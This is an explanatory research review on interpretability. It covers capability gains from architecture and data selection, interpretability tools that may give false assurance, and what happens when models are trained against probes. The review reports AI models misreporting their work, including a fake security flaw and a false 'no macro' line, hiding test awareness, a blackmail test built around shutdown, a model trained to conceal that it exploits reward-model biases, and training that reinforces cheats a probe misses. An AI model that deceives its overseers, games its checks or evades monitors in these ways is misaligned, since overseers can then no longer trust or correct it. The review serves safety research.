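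Other developers combine attention with layers such as DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, which also keeps a fixed-size memory. *Attention mechanism distribution*, a tally on the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka's website, lists 15 open-weight models with DeltaNet or similar layers and 7 with Mamba-type or related recurrent layers.

These hybrids mainly save memory. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 that has 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. The attention layers together store 64 kibibytes for each token, or 16 gibibytes for the longest text the model accepts. If all 64 layers used this kind of attention, they would need 64 gibibytes for the same text. Using less memory makes it easier to run a model on long documents and long tasks, which is a gain in practical capability even if the model reasons no better.

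It is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed to these designs, and its contribution probably shrinks with each generation. DeltaNet grew out of linear attention, which is older than the research on induction heads. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a review of state-space models, conclude that attention is still better at exact retrieval and associative recall, the ability H3 was meant to provide. In the hybrids studied in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), ordinary attention retrieves the information, although the linear attention layers help determine what it retrieves.

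Developers can also find good hybrids without any theory of how they work. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an automated search by the company Liquid AI that scored designs on benchmark tasks and on their speed and memory use on real devices. The search repeatedly selected short convolutions, which take little compute, with a few attention layers. Adding state-space or linear attention layers did not improve quality. The test isn't completely independent, because Hyena also uses short convolutions and the search could only combine components that people had already invented. But the result suggests that trial and error can do much of what the interpretability-inspired tests did.

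Some developers have decided against these designs. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, returned to full attention in its M2 model after using linear attention. Raschka remarks in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that recent models are surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. So although architecture is the best-documented route from interpretability to capability, it probably doesn't explain much of the improvement in language models since 2019.

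### Attention sinks and cheaper models

Attention sinks are a clearer case of researchers fixing something they saw inside a model. An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads put the unneeded weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first one in the text. That token is called the attention sink.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a developer discards the oldest tokens to save memory on long texts, the model's predictions become very poor because the attention sink is lost. Keeping the first four tokens mostly solves the problem and requires no retraining. This gain in efficiency came directly from looking at attention patterns.

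A developer can also build the sink into the model by adding an extra term to the formula for the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $b$ is a number the model learns in training. Suppose three earlier tokens are all irrelevant and each scores −4. Without the extra term, each gets a weight of one third, so the head copies a mixture of irrelevant information. With the term included and $b = 0$, the three weights sum to about 0.05, and the head contributes almost nothing.

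OpenAI adopted this in gpt-oss, its open-weight model family of 2025. *LLM Architecture Evolution* lists "Attention Sinks implemented as learned bias logits" among the family's features. OpenAI's description compares the change to attention sinks and to a similar fix that the programmer Evan Miller proposed in 2023 after studying the formula. So research on attention sinks did reach a widely used model, but OpenAI could probably have made the change from Miller's argument alone.

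Alibaba's Qwen models use gated attention, which multiplies an attention head's output by numbers that can be close to zero. This gives the head another way to contribute almost nothing. Researchers on the Qwen team reported in 2025 that gating improved performance and largely removed attention sinks. They chose it after comparing more than 30 variants. The research on sinks helped explain why the change worked, but the team would have chosen it through ordinary experiments anyway.

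It is hard to tell how much either change improved the finished models, because their developers changed many other things at the same time. Knowledge of attention sinks has strongly influenced the design of real models, but the size of the gain is uncertain and probably modest.

### Using attention heads to choose training data

The finding about internals plays a much larger part in data selection. In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance started from earlier research on retrieval heads. These are attention heads that copy relevant information from elsewhere in the text, and they seem to matter for reasoning too. Hua and colleagues guessed that texts a model can't predict well without these heads would be good for teaching a larger model to reason.

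They tested this with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. First they gave it 800 retrieval exercises, in which it had to find the sentence that went with a random 32-character key, and picked out the 5% of heads that did most of the copying. They then disabled those heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each text in a large collection:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{disabled}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{normal}}}$$

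$L$ is the model's average prediction error, called the loss. If disabling the heads raises the loss on a text from 2.0 to 2.5, the text scores 0.25. Hua and colleagues compared scores only between texts of the same kind, such as mathematics or code, and selected the top 20%, which came to 73 billion of the collection's 241 billion tokens.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one from the ordinary collection and the other from the collection plus an extra copy of the selected texts. If every copy was sampled equally often, the first model trained on each text about four times, while the second trained on each selected text about six times and every other text about three times.

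| Benchmark | Ordinary collection | With extra copies of selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.05 | 51.48 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.36 | 22.03 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 24.50 | 26.30 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.00 | 23.73 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.02 | 26.55 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.24 | 68.03 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 44.51 | 45.26 |

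Hua and colleagues emphasize the gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points on the first five benchmarks. The average gain across all the benchmarks was 0.75 points, and several scores fell. The average gain had been 1.25 points about three quarters of the way through training, and they attribute the drop partly to the models reading the same limited collection repeatedly.

Some evidence suggests that the heads matter in the way Hua and colleagues supposed. The larger model tended to improve on the benchmarks where the small model did much worse without its retrieval heads. Selecting texts with a 7-billion-parameter model instead also gave better results on several difficult benchmarks.

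The main weakness is the comparison with a model trained without extra copies, which shows that repeating the selected texts helped, but not that retrieval heads chose them better than a simpler method could have. A better test would train a third model with extra copies chosen by an ordinary classifier. Hua and colleagues did compare their selection with that of a classifier trained to find educational texts. The two selections had very similar vocabularies on general web text. On code and mathematics they differed more, and GPT-4o rated the texts chosen with retrieval heads as requiring more reasoning.

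This case gets the highest grade for dependence on interpretability, because the method would not exist without the finding, but a low grade for the size of the gain. Developers already put a lot of effort into finding good training data, so some of the gain would probably have come anyway. The method is still attractive because it needs no human labels or separately trained classifier. It also shows that a general finding about attention can be used to improve capabilities without a new architecture.

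### Debugging leaves less of a record

Interpretability could also help developers find and fix the causes of a model's failures. Programmers in other fields rely on detailed inspection tools, so it would be surprising if AI developers got nothing from them. This benefit is the hardest to assess because a developer who finds a fault during training may just fix it without publishing anything, whereas a new architecture usually comes with a paper and a comparison to other architectures.

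The best public example so far is Goodfire's work on reducing hallucinations, which improves both safety and capability because a model that makes fewer false statements is also more useful. If customers use Goodfire's Silico platform to remove unwanted behaviors, they will often get better models too.

Whether developers would make such gains without studying internals depends on how visible the fault is. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was obvious to users, and OpenAI apparently fixed it without interpretability. Knowledge of internals should be more useful when several causes produce the same bad output, or when a model does well on tests for the wrong reason. This is a plausible reason to expect a large effect in the future, but there is little public evidence of one in leading models today.

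### What companies credit for their recent progress

The gains in these cases look small beside the recent pace of AI progress. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data for an assessment published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

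Suppose progress was 1 unit a month in the earlier period and is now 2. If AI assistance accounts for more than half of the increase, everything else that sped up, including any new boost from human interpretability research, accounts for less than half a unit.

This puts an upper limit only on what interpretability added to the acceleration. If it had contributed 0.1 units a month in both periods, an account of what changed would not include it. The categories also overlap, because AI systems that help with research may help with interpretability too. If they made a discovery about a model's internals that improved the next model, METR's estimate would count that as AI assistance.

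Outsiders can't check the underlying evidence for such discoveries because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers. The redacted material may or may not include techniques based on interpretability.

The redactions also suggest that the published cases are not a representative sample. Academics did most of the work on H3 and Hyena and had good reason to publish it. A company that similarly improved its own models would have a strong commercial reason to keep the finding secret. Anyone who uses the public record to judge proposals to limit publication should therefore expect it to understate interpretability's contribution to capabilities, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

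Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's long-term trend, Google DeepMind credited more computing power and organizational investment.

This explanation doesn't isolate interpretability either, because "organizational investment" could cover almost any kind of research, including work by the company's own interpretability team. The company's statements are also hard to reconcile. In an interview published in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Since the company's accounts of its largest sources of progress differ this much within two months, they are unlikely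 to be precise about a small one.

To measure how much interpretability has added to models' capabilities, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a change that came from studying internals, as Fu and colleagues did with GSS and H3. They could afford this because their models had only about 125 million parameters. The same comparison on today's leading models would be extremely expensive, and a company that ran one and found a large gain would probably not publish it.

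## Do partial explanations create false assurance?

An interpretability tool can cause false assurance only if its account of the model is wrong or incomplete and somebody relies on that account anyway. The harm depends on how much users check as well as on how often the tool is wrong, so even a fairly accurate tool can do a lot of harm if its users check nothing. Developers and reviewers have published a good deal about the tools' errors, but the evidence about reliance comes mostly from experiments in which people take advice from an AI.

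### Activations translated into English

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers record a model's activations at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, takes in these numbers in place of a word and writes a short description of them.
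3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring the reconstructor closer.

The score is $1 - E/E_0$, where $E$ is the reconstructor's squared error and $E_0$ is the error from always guessing the average activation. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so reconstructing activations from the descriptions gave 60% to 80% less error than guessing the average.

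Training never rewards a description for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

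The tool has still found things that behavior alone did not explain. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

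The most important finding for safety is that Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic applied the tool to 50 random tokens from each response and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses were test-aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it was being tested. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

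That comparison is essential because a response counts as test-aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation, which magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware. The measure also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from recognizing tests, and it stayed level or fell when they made test questions more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but the percentages don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested.

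In one evaluation, which tests whether a model will resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 often wrote that it suspected a test. This was the only evaluation whose outputs contained many known cases of such awareness, and the tool found fewer cases than the model had stated. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the tool's descriptions of tokens right next to those statements did not mention a test.

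The descriptions also contain false statements "at a substantial rate", and more training did not reduce that rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about specific details, and true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes. They can check statements about the text the model was reading, but nobody can check statements about what the model is planning or believes, which are the ones an auditor mainly wants.

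### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second tool, published in July 2026, is cheaper and closer to the model's own arithmetic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a pattern of activations makes a model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. The researchers work out how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would change the final layer, and average the result over a thousand texts. For activations $h$, the lens then gives every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a score:

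$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J h)$$

$J$ is the table of averaged effects, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the result, and $W$ is the part of the model that converts final-layer activations to words. Averaging separates the words a pattern generally makes the model more likely to produce from those it happens to lead to in one text.

In audits, the lens's highest-scoring words often pointed to something the model had not written. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a security flaw in some code, it inserted a fake one to present as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

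The best-known case uses the blackmail test, in which an AI reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the AI down. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the emails, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 words and fragments related to tests and pretence. The share of runs in which the model's output described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Even so, its ordinary behavior had made it look safer than it was, as was also the case when Anthropic steered the same model away from recognizing tests.

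Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the paper publicly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* found it persuasive overall but raised a doubt about this experiment. Deleting the directions may simply have stopped the model from saying "test", and not saying it was in a test could itself have changed how the model went on to act.

The model did not mention a test in about 52 of the original runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. If not mentioning a test were alone enough to produce the 7% rate, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This assumes these runs were otherwise like the rest, which they may not have been. The reviewer also thought some real effect was likely.

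The lens gives only single words, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text the model reads) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", if at all. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "blackmail" could mean that the model is considering blackmail or that it has noticed the temptation. Some of the word lists make no sense. The researchers also found that well-practiced computations can bypass the representations that the lens reads, and they expect that a bad habit reinforced often enough might do the same. They don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

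The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and considers it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but failed to reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model is weaker or the team made a mistake. The reviewer still wants to use the lens in audits of Gemini. A tool with these faults is well worth having as a source of leads, but the faults matter much more when a developer treats the absence of alarming words as evidence of safety.

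### Explanations that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Researchers can also misread parts of a model they have studied closely. They often assign an attention head a role, such as addition, once it has passed a few standard tests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) adds a harder test, using three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One case involved sums with clock times. Disabling five attention heads in a Qwen model made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on these sums, and at most 1.6 times less likely on any other kind of task. A probe could identify the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the most important head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude that this head helps to select the operation.

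Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activations carried an instruction to add, the model should have switched to addition. The copied activations made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely, but activations from a control prompt with the same operation as the receiving prompt had a slightly larger effect, a factor of about 3.8. The head therefore carried something general about the prompt, not an instruction to add.

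Quirke ran the full test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the heads didn't transfer a computation cleanly in any of them. The method did detect reusable instructions in some settings where other research had already found them, so it can produce a positive result. The negative results show that three kinds of evidence, each reasonable by itself, can suggest that a head has a role it doesn't have. They don't prove that the models have no part that carries reusable instructions.

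Sparse autoencoders produce far too many features for people to interpret by hand, so researchers ask one language model to describe each feature and another to score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied this procedure on two models and found that the scores were much less stable than expected.

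Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs. One study varied the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Under all four scoring methods, these choices together caused more variation in the scores than the autoencoder's design did. With one method on the smaller model, the random sample alone caused 59% of the variation, and the design caused less than 7%.

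Mean scores stayed fairly steady while individual features moved up and down the ranking, so the averages hide the instability. Under three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. With about 250 features to choose from, two lists of ten picked at random would share fewer than one feature on average. A safety team that inspects only the best-explained features may therefore be looking at a more or less arbitrary selection.

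van der Ben and colleagues measured whether the scores are consistent, not whether the descriptions are true. Some of the variation between collections of texts may also be real, since a feature could stand for something that occurs only in computer code. That can't explain the variation between random samples from the same collection.

Even careful work on tiny networks has needed repeated correction. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a few objects. A 2023 study gave one explanation, a 2024 study called it incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete. Each explanation fitted the evidence available at the time. All three studies examined networks far simpler than a language model, and none had to deal with a deceptive system.

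False confidence is perhaps the "most insidious" danger of mechanistic interpretability, according to the survey. In one example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and reports that there isn't one. In another, the team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to bad behavior, but the deception depends on features with harmless descriptions. Tools such as sparse autoencoders also replace the model with a simpler stand-in, which may reach similar results by a different method. Finding nothing in the stand-in is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

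### Whether people believe explanations too readily

These errors create false assurance only if people fail to discount explanations properly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on this. It asked 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions and showed them an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

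| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high in every condition because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when the AI was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident in wrong answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (28%, down from 65%). Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

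Explanations still improved accuracy on balance for any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time, because above that rate the 11-point gain on right answers outweighs the 4.6-point loss on wrong ones. That trade-off is good for trivia but poor for a safety audit, where wrongly approving a dangerous model may do far more harm than wrongly doubting a safe one.

An earlier study quoted in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) found that people take an explanation as "a general signal of competence" and do not evaluate its content, which may be why explanations persuade them. The people Kim and colleagues tested were somewhat critical, though. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with 70% of those answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the questions may also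 have differed in other ways.

Wrong advice that comes with an explanation can mislead professionals too. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose the right antidepressant 35.7% of the time without a recommendation, and 26.2% of the time with a wrong one that came with an explanation of which patient characteristics it was based on. Some of this drop may have come from the wrong recommendation itself, but other kinds of explanation did not lower accuracy significantly, which suggests that this kind contributed.

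Other experiments found no such effect. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, people choosing job candidates saw heatmaps of what the AI had relied on. The heatmaps neither made them follow wrong advice more often nor improved their performance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase how closely people followed the AI, perhaps because everyone who could be persuaded had already been persuaded by the suggestion alone.

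*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues found that explanations lowered the odds of disagreeing with a wrong answer by about 25%. The 2026 result is too imprecise to contradict this, because its margin of error includes a drop of up to 31% in the odds of overriding wrong advice.

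Explanations sometimes make people accept more errors, though the effect is usually modest and depends on the kind of explanation. Fluent paragraphs seem riskier than heatmaps, so natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions look much like the paragraphs Theta gave, call for some extra caution. However, the participants in these experiments were judging individual answers, not deciding whether to release a model. Auditors have more time and other tools to check with, though they may also be under pressure to finish. Their managers, like the investors who told governments that AI was no longer a black box, may see only the conclusion.

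### What a clean reading is worth

Some arithmetic shows how the two failures combine. Suppose that 10% of a developer's models are misaligned, and that a detector flags 60% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and the detector misses 40 of them. It passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. The probability that a model with a clean reading is misaligned is therefore

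$$\frac{40}{40 + 855} \approx 4.5\%$$

The clean reading cuts the risk by more than half. But the 60% has to come from somewhere, usually from models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. Suppose the detector flags only 10% of the misaligned models that matter, perhaps because they have learned their bad habits so well that the habits bypass what it reads, or because training has weakened it. It then misses 90 of the 100:

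$$\frac{90}{90 + 855} \approx 9.5\%$$

The developer has learned almost nothing from the reading, though it looks exactly the same as before. The harm comes from what the developer does next, not from the reading itself, since 9.5% is still slightly better than 10%.

Suppose other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access, stop 80% of the disasters that a misaligned model would otherwise cause. Before anyone uses the detector, the chance of a disaster is 20% of 10%, or 2%. After a clean reading, the developer relaxes the safeguards so that they stop only 60%.

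| | Risk of misalignment | Disasters stopped | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Clean reading, as the developer sees it | 4.5% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Clean reading, in fact | 9.5% | 60% | 3.8% |

The developer thinks the change is safe and slightly beneficial, but the chance of a disaster has almost doubled. If the detector catches 60% of misaligned models, the safeguards could weaken from 80% to about 55% before the developer would be worse off than without the detector, but if it catches 10%, they could weaken only to 79%.

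A flag is much more informative than a clean reading. With the better detector, 60 of the 105 flagged models (57%) are misaligned. Even with the worse detector, 10 of 55 (18%) are, which is nearly double the starting risk and a good reason to investigate. This supports using tools such as the Jacobian lens to look for misalignment, while giving little weight to a clean reading.

People can also be falsely assured about individual statements. Suppose an AI without internet access tells the person guarding it that it needs access to stop a cyberattack. The guard might normally dismiss this as a possible trick, but has a lie detector that passes 95% of true statements and, the guard believes, 40% of lies. If the guard initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, a pass raises their estimate that it is true to about 70%. If the detector actually passes 90% of this AI's lies, the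 estimate should rise only to 51%.

A dishonest AI would therefore be more persuasive with the detector than without it. Even a perfect detector would not fully solve the problem, because an AI can manipulate people with carefully chosen true statements, and these work better when the listener can verify them. The concern applies mainly to very capable systems, and nobody has yet shown that a lie detector would work on one. A guard would also have particular reason to distrust a detector that the AI itself had supplied.

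### Testing the tools before trusting them

Researchers can test a written description causally, much as they test a probe by deleting its direction to see whether behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time. The result shows that the description captured something the model uses, but each of the other statements in the description would need its own test.

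Quirke's result shows that causal tests need controls. Without the control prompt, the sum with clock times would have looked like a modest success. Anthropic used similar comparisons when it tested the Jacobian lens on a model with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal, so the lens does not produce them for every model.

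To interpret a result that shows no problem, researchers need the opposite kind of control, a case where the tool should find something. They can create one by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The model with the hidden goal, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, came from such an exercise. Its makers trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

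Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit this model. Without seeing any of the model's training data, the agent could use a natural language autoencoder to work out that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, although they did mention some of the individual biases. The logit lens, an older and simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, gave neither "reward" nor "bias". An auditor with only the logit lens might have seen no sign of the hidden goal.

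Planting flaws is the best available way to estimate how much a detector misses, but there are usually too few planted flaws for a precise estimate. If auditors find 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. In the earlier example, the risk left after a clean reading could then be from about 2% to 7%.

The other weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that planting a flaw may disturb a model's internals, for example by keeping the same narrow topic active all the time. That would explain why a model that is only doing multiplication has "reward" near the top of its list. A flaw that developed gradually as a side effect of ordinary training might leave fainter traces. Auditors can make the exercise more realistic by planting flaws in several ways,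 but they can't be sure they have imitated the kind they are worried about.

The easiest remedy is to state what an analysis covered when it finds no problem. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report what fraction of the model they examined and to word their conclusions narrowly, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the strongest measured influence. They also want any analysis of internals to be accompanied by behavioral and adversarial tests. van der Ben and colleagues offer a checklist of details to report and a stability check to run before treating a difference in scores as real. A developer could also report how many planted flaws the tool missed, the number the arithmetic above depends on.

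Written limits help only if readers act on them, and there is some evidence that they do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis task and reports that such warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends going further by requiring users to answer a question, such as why the AI's advice might be wrong, before they can accept it.

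Auditors should also have easy access to the underlying evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people looked at the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. This is a reason not to tidy up a tool's output too much. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contradict themselves, and Anthropic suggests having other AI models summarize them in bulk. Summaries would save auditors a lot of reading, but they could remove the contradictions that might have led auditors to check the evidence.

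## Does training against a probe remove bad behaviour or hide it?

A detector can miss many misaligned models even if no developer has trained a model on its readings. The main objection to training on them is that the detector will then miss more. Defenders reply that, in the right setup, training changes the model's bad behavior instead of hiding it from the detector. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training small models against probes.

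The probe's reading would fall whether the model stopped behaving badly or only stopped triggering the probe, so researchers measure the behavior separately, usually by having another model judge the outputs. Many also fit a new probe after training to see whether the activations still contain the information the old one used.

### Two ways to train on a probe

One way is to add the probe's reading to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used this version:

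$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the model's ordinary error at predicting text, $p(h)$ is the probe's reading for activations $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reading counts towards the loss. Training reduces the loss by gradient descent, so it has to calculate how the reading would change with each activation. For the toy probe with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and a reading of 0.62, these rates of change are $p(1-p)$ times the weights, or about 0.12, 0.24 and 0.12. The quickest way to lower the reading is to lower all three activations, the second twice as much as the others. Training adjusts the model's parameters to do this, whether or not the model becomes more honest.

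The other way is to use the reading in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and training changes the parameters $\theta$ roughly as follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$, and the gradient next to it is the change in parameters that would make this answer more likely. The term in brackets is the answer's reward $r_i$ minus the average reward $\bar{r}$. It determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and by how much. If the probe flags an answer, the developer subtracts a penalty from $r_i$.

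The formula has no term for giving the same answer with different activations, so the pressure to evade the probe is less direct than with a loss penalty. Some pressure remains because answers that the probe fails to flag still get a higher reward.

### When honesty pays

To illustrate this indirect pressure with invented rewards, suppose a model answers a prompt three times. The honest answer earns 0.7, perhaps because it solves only part of a hard problem. The other two answers cheat, and each would earn 1.0 without the probe. The probe flags one, and a penalty of 0.8 reduces its reward to 0.2. The probe misses the other, which keeps its reward of 1.0.

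| Answer | Reward minus average, if honesty earns 0.7 | Reward minus average, if honesty earns 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.07 | +0.27 |
| Flagged cheat | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Missed cheat | +0.37 | +0.27 |

When honesty earns 0.7, training reinforces a cheat that the probe misses more than five times as strongly as the honest answer. Cheating may still earn less than honesty on average. If the probe misses a fraction $m$ of cheats, cheating earns $0.2 + 0.8m$ on average, which is more than 0.7 only when $m$ is above 62.5%. But training reinforces the cheats that the probe misses and discourages the rest, so $m$ may rise above that threshold.

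When a model earns the full reward of 1.0 for being honest, it can at best match that by cheating, and only if the probe misses every cheat. This removes the incentive to learn undetectable cheating, but a model that already cheats undetected would have no incentive to stop.

### Toxic comments and a one-billion-parameter model

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model from Google, in a version that had not yet had the training that makes a model polite. They gave it 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions and had it write five replies to each. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of the five, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. This method, called direct preference optimization, resembles the reward method in that no gradient passes through the probe. For comparison, they repeated the experiment using an ordinary text classifier to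 choose the replies.

They judged the result partly by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The held-out probes in the table were not used in training, and the retrained probes were fitted to the model's activations after training.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
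|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training against the classifier reduced this slightly more than training against the probes, but the same classifier also scored the final replies, so that model was tested on the measure it had been trained to satisfy. The test also used only 100 comments, and a difference of three toxic replies could easily be due to chance.

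More surprisingly, the AUC figures show that toxicity was harder to detect in the activations after training with the text classifier, which never used them, than after training with a probe. If this result is reliable, keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences pushes the model to keep representing the difference between toxic and harmless replies.

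They ran each version with only one seed (the number that sets a training run's random choices), and they call the results noisy. They also can't tell whether the probe-trained model stopped producing toxic thoughts or still has them and writes something milder. The high AUC fits either explanation, but it shows a developer could still detect toxicity, which is useful in both cases.

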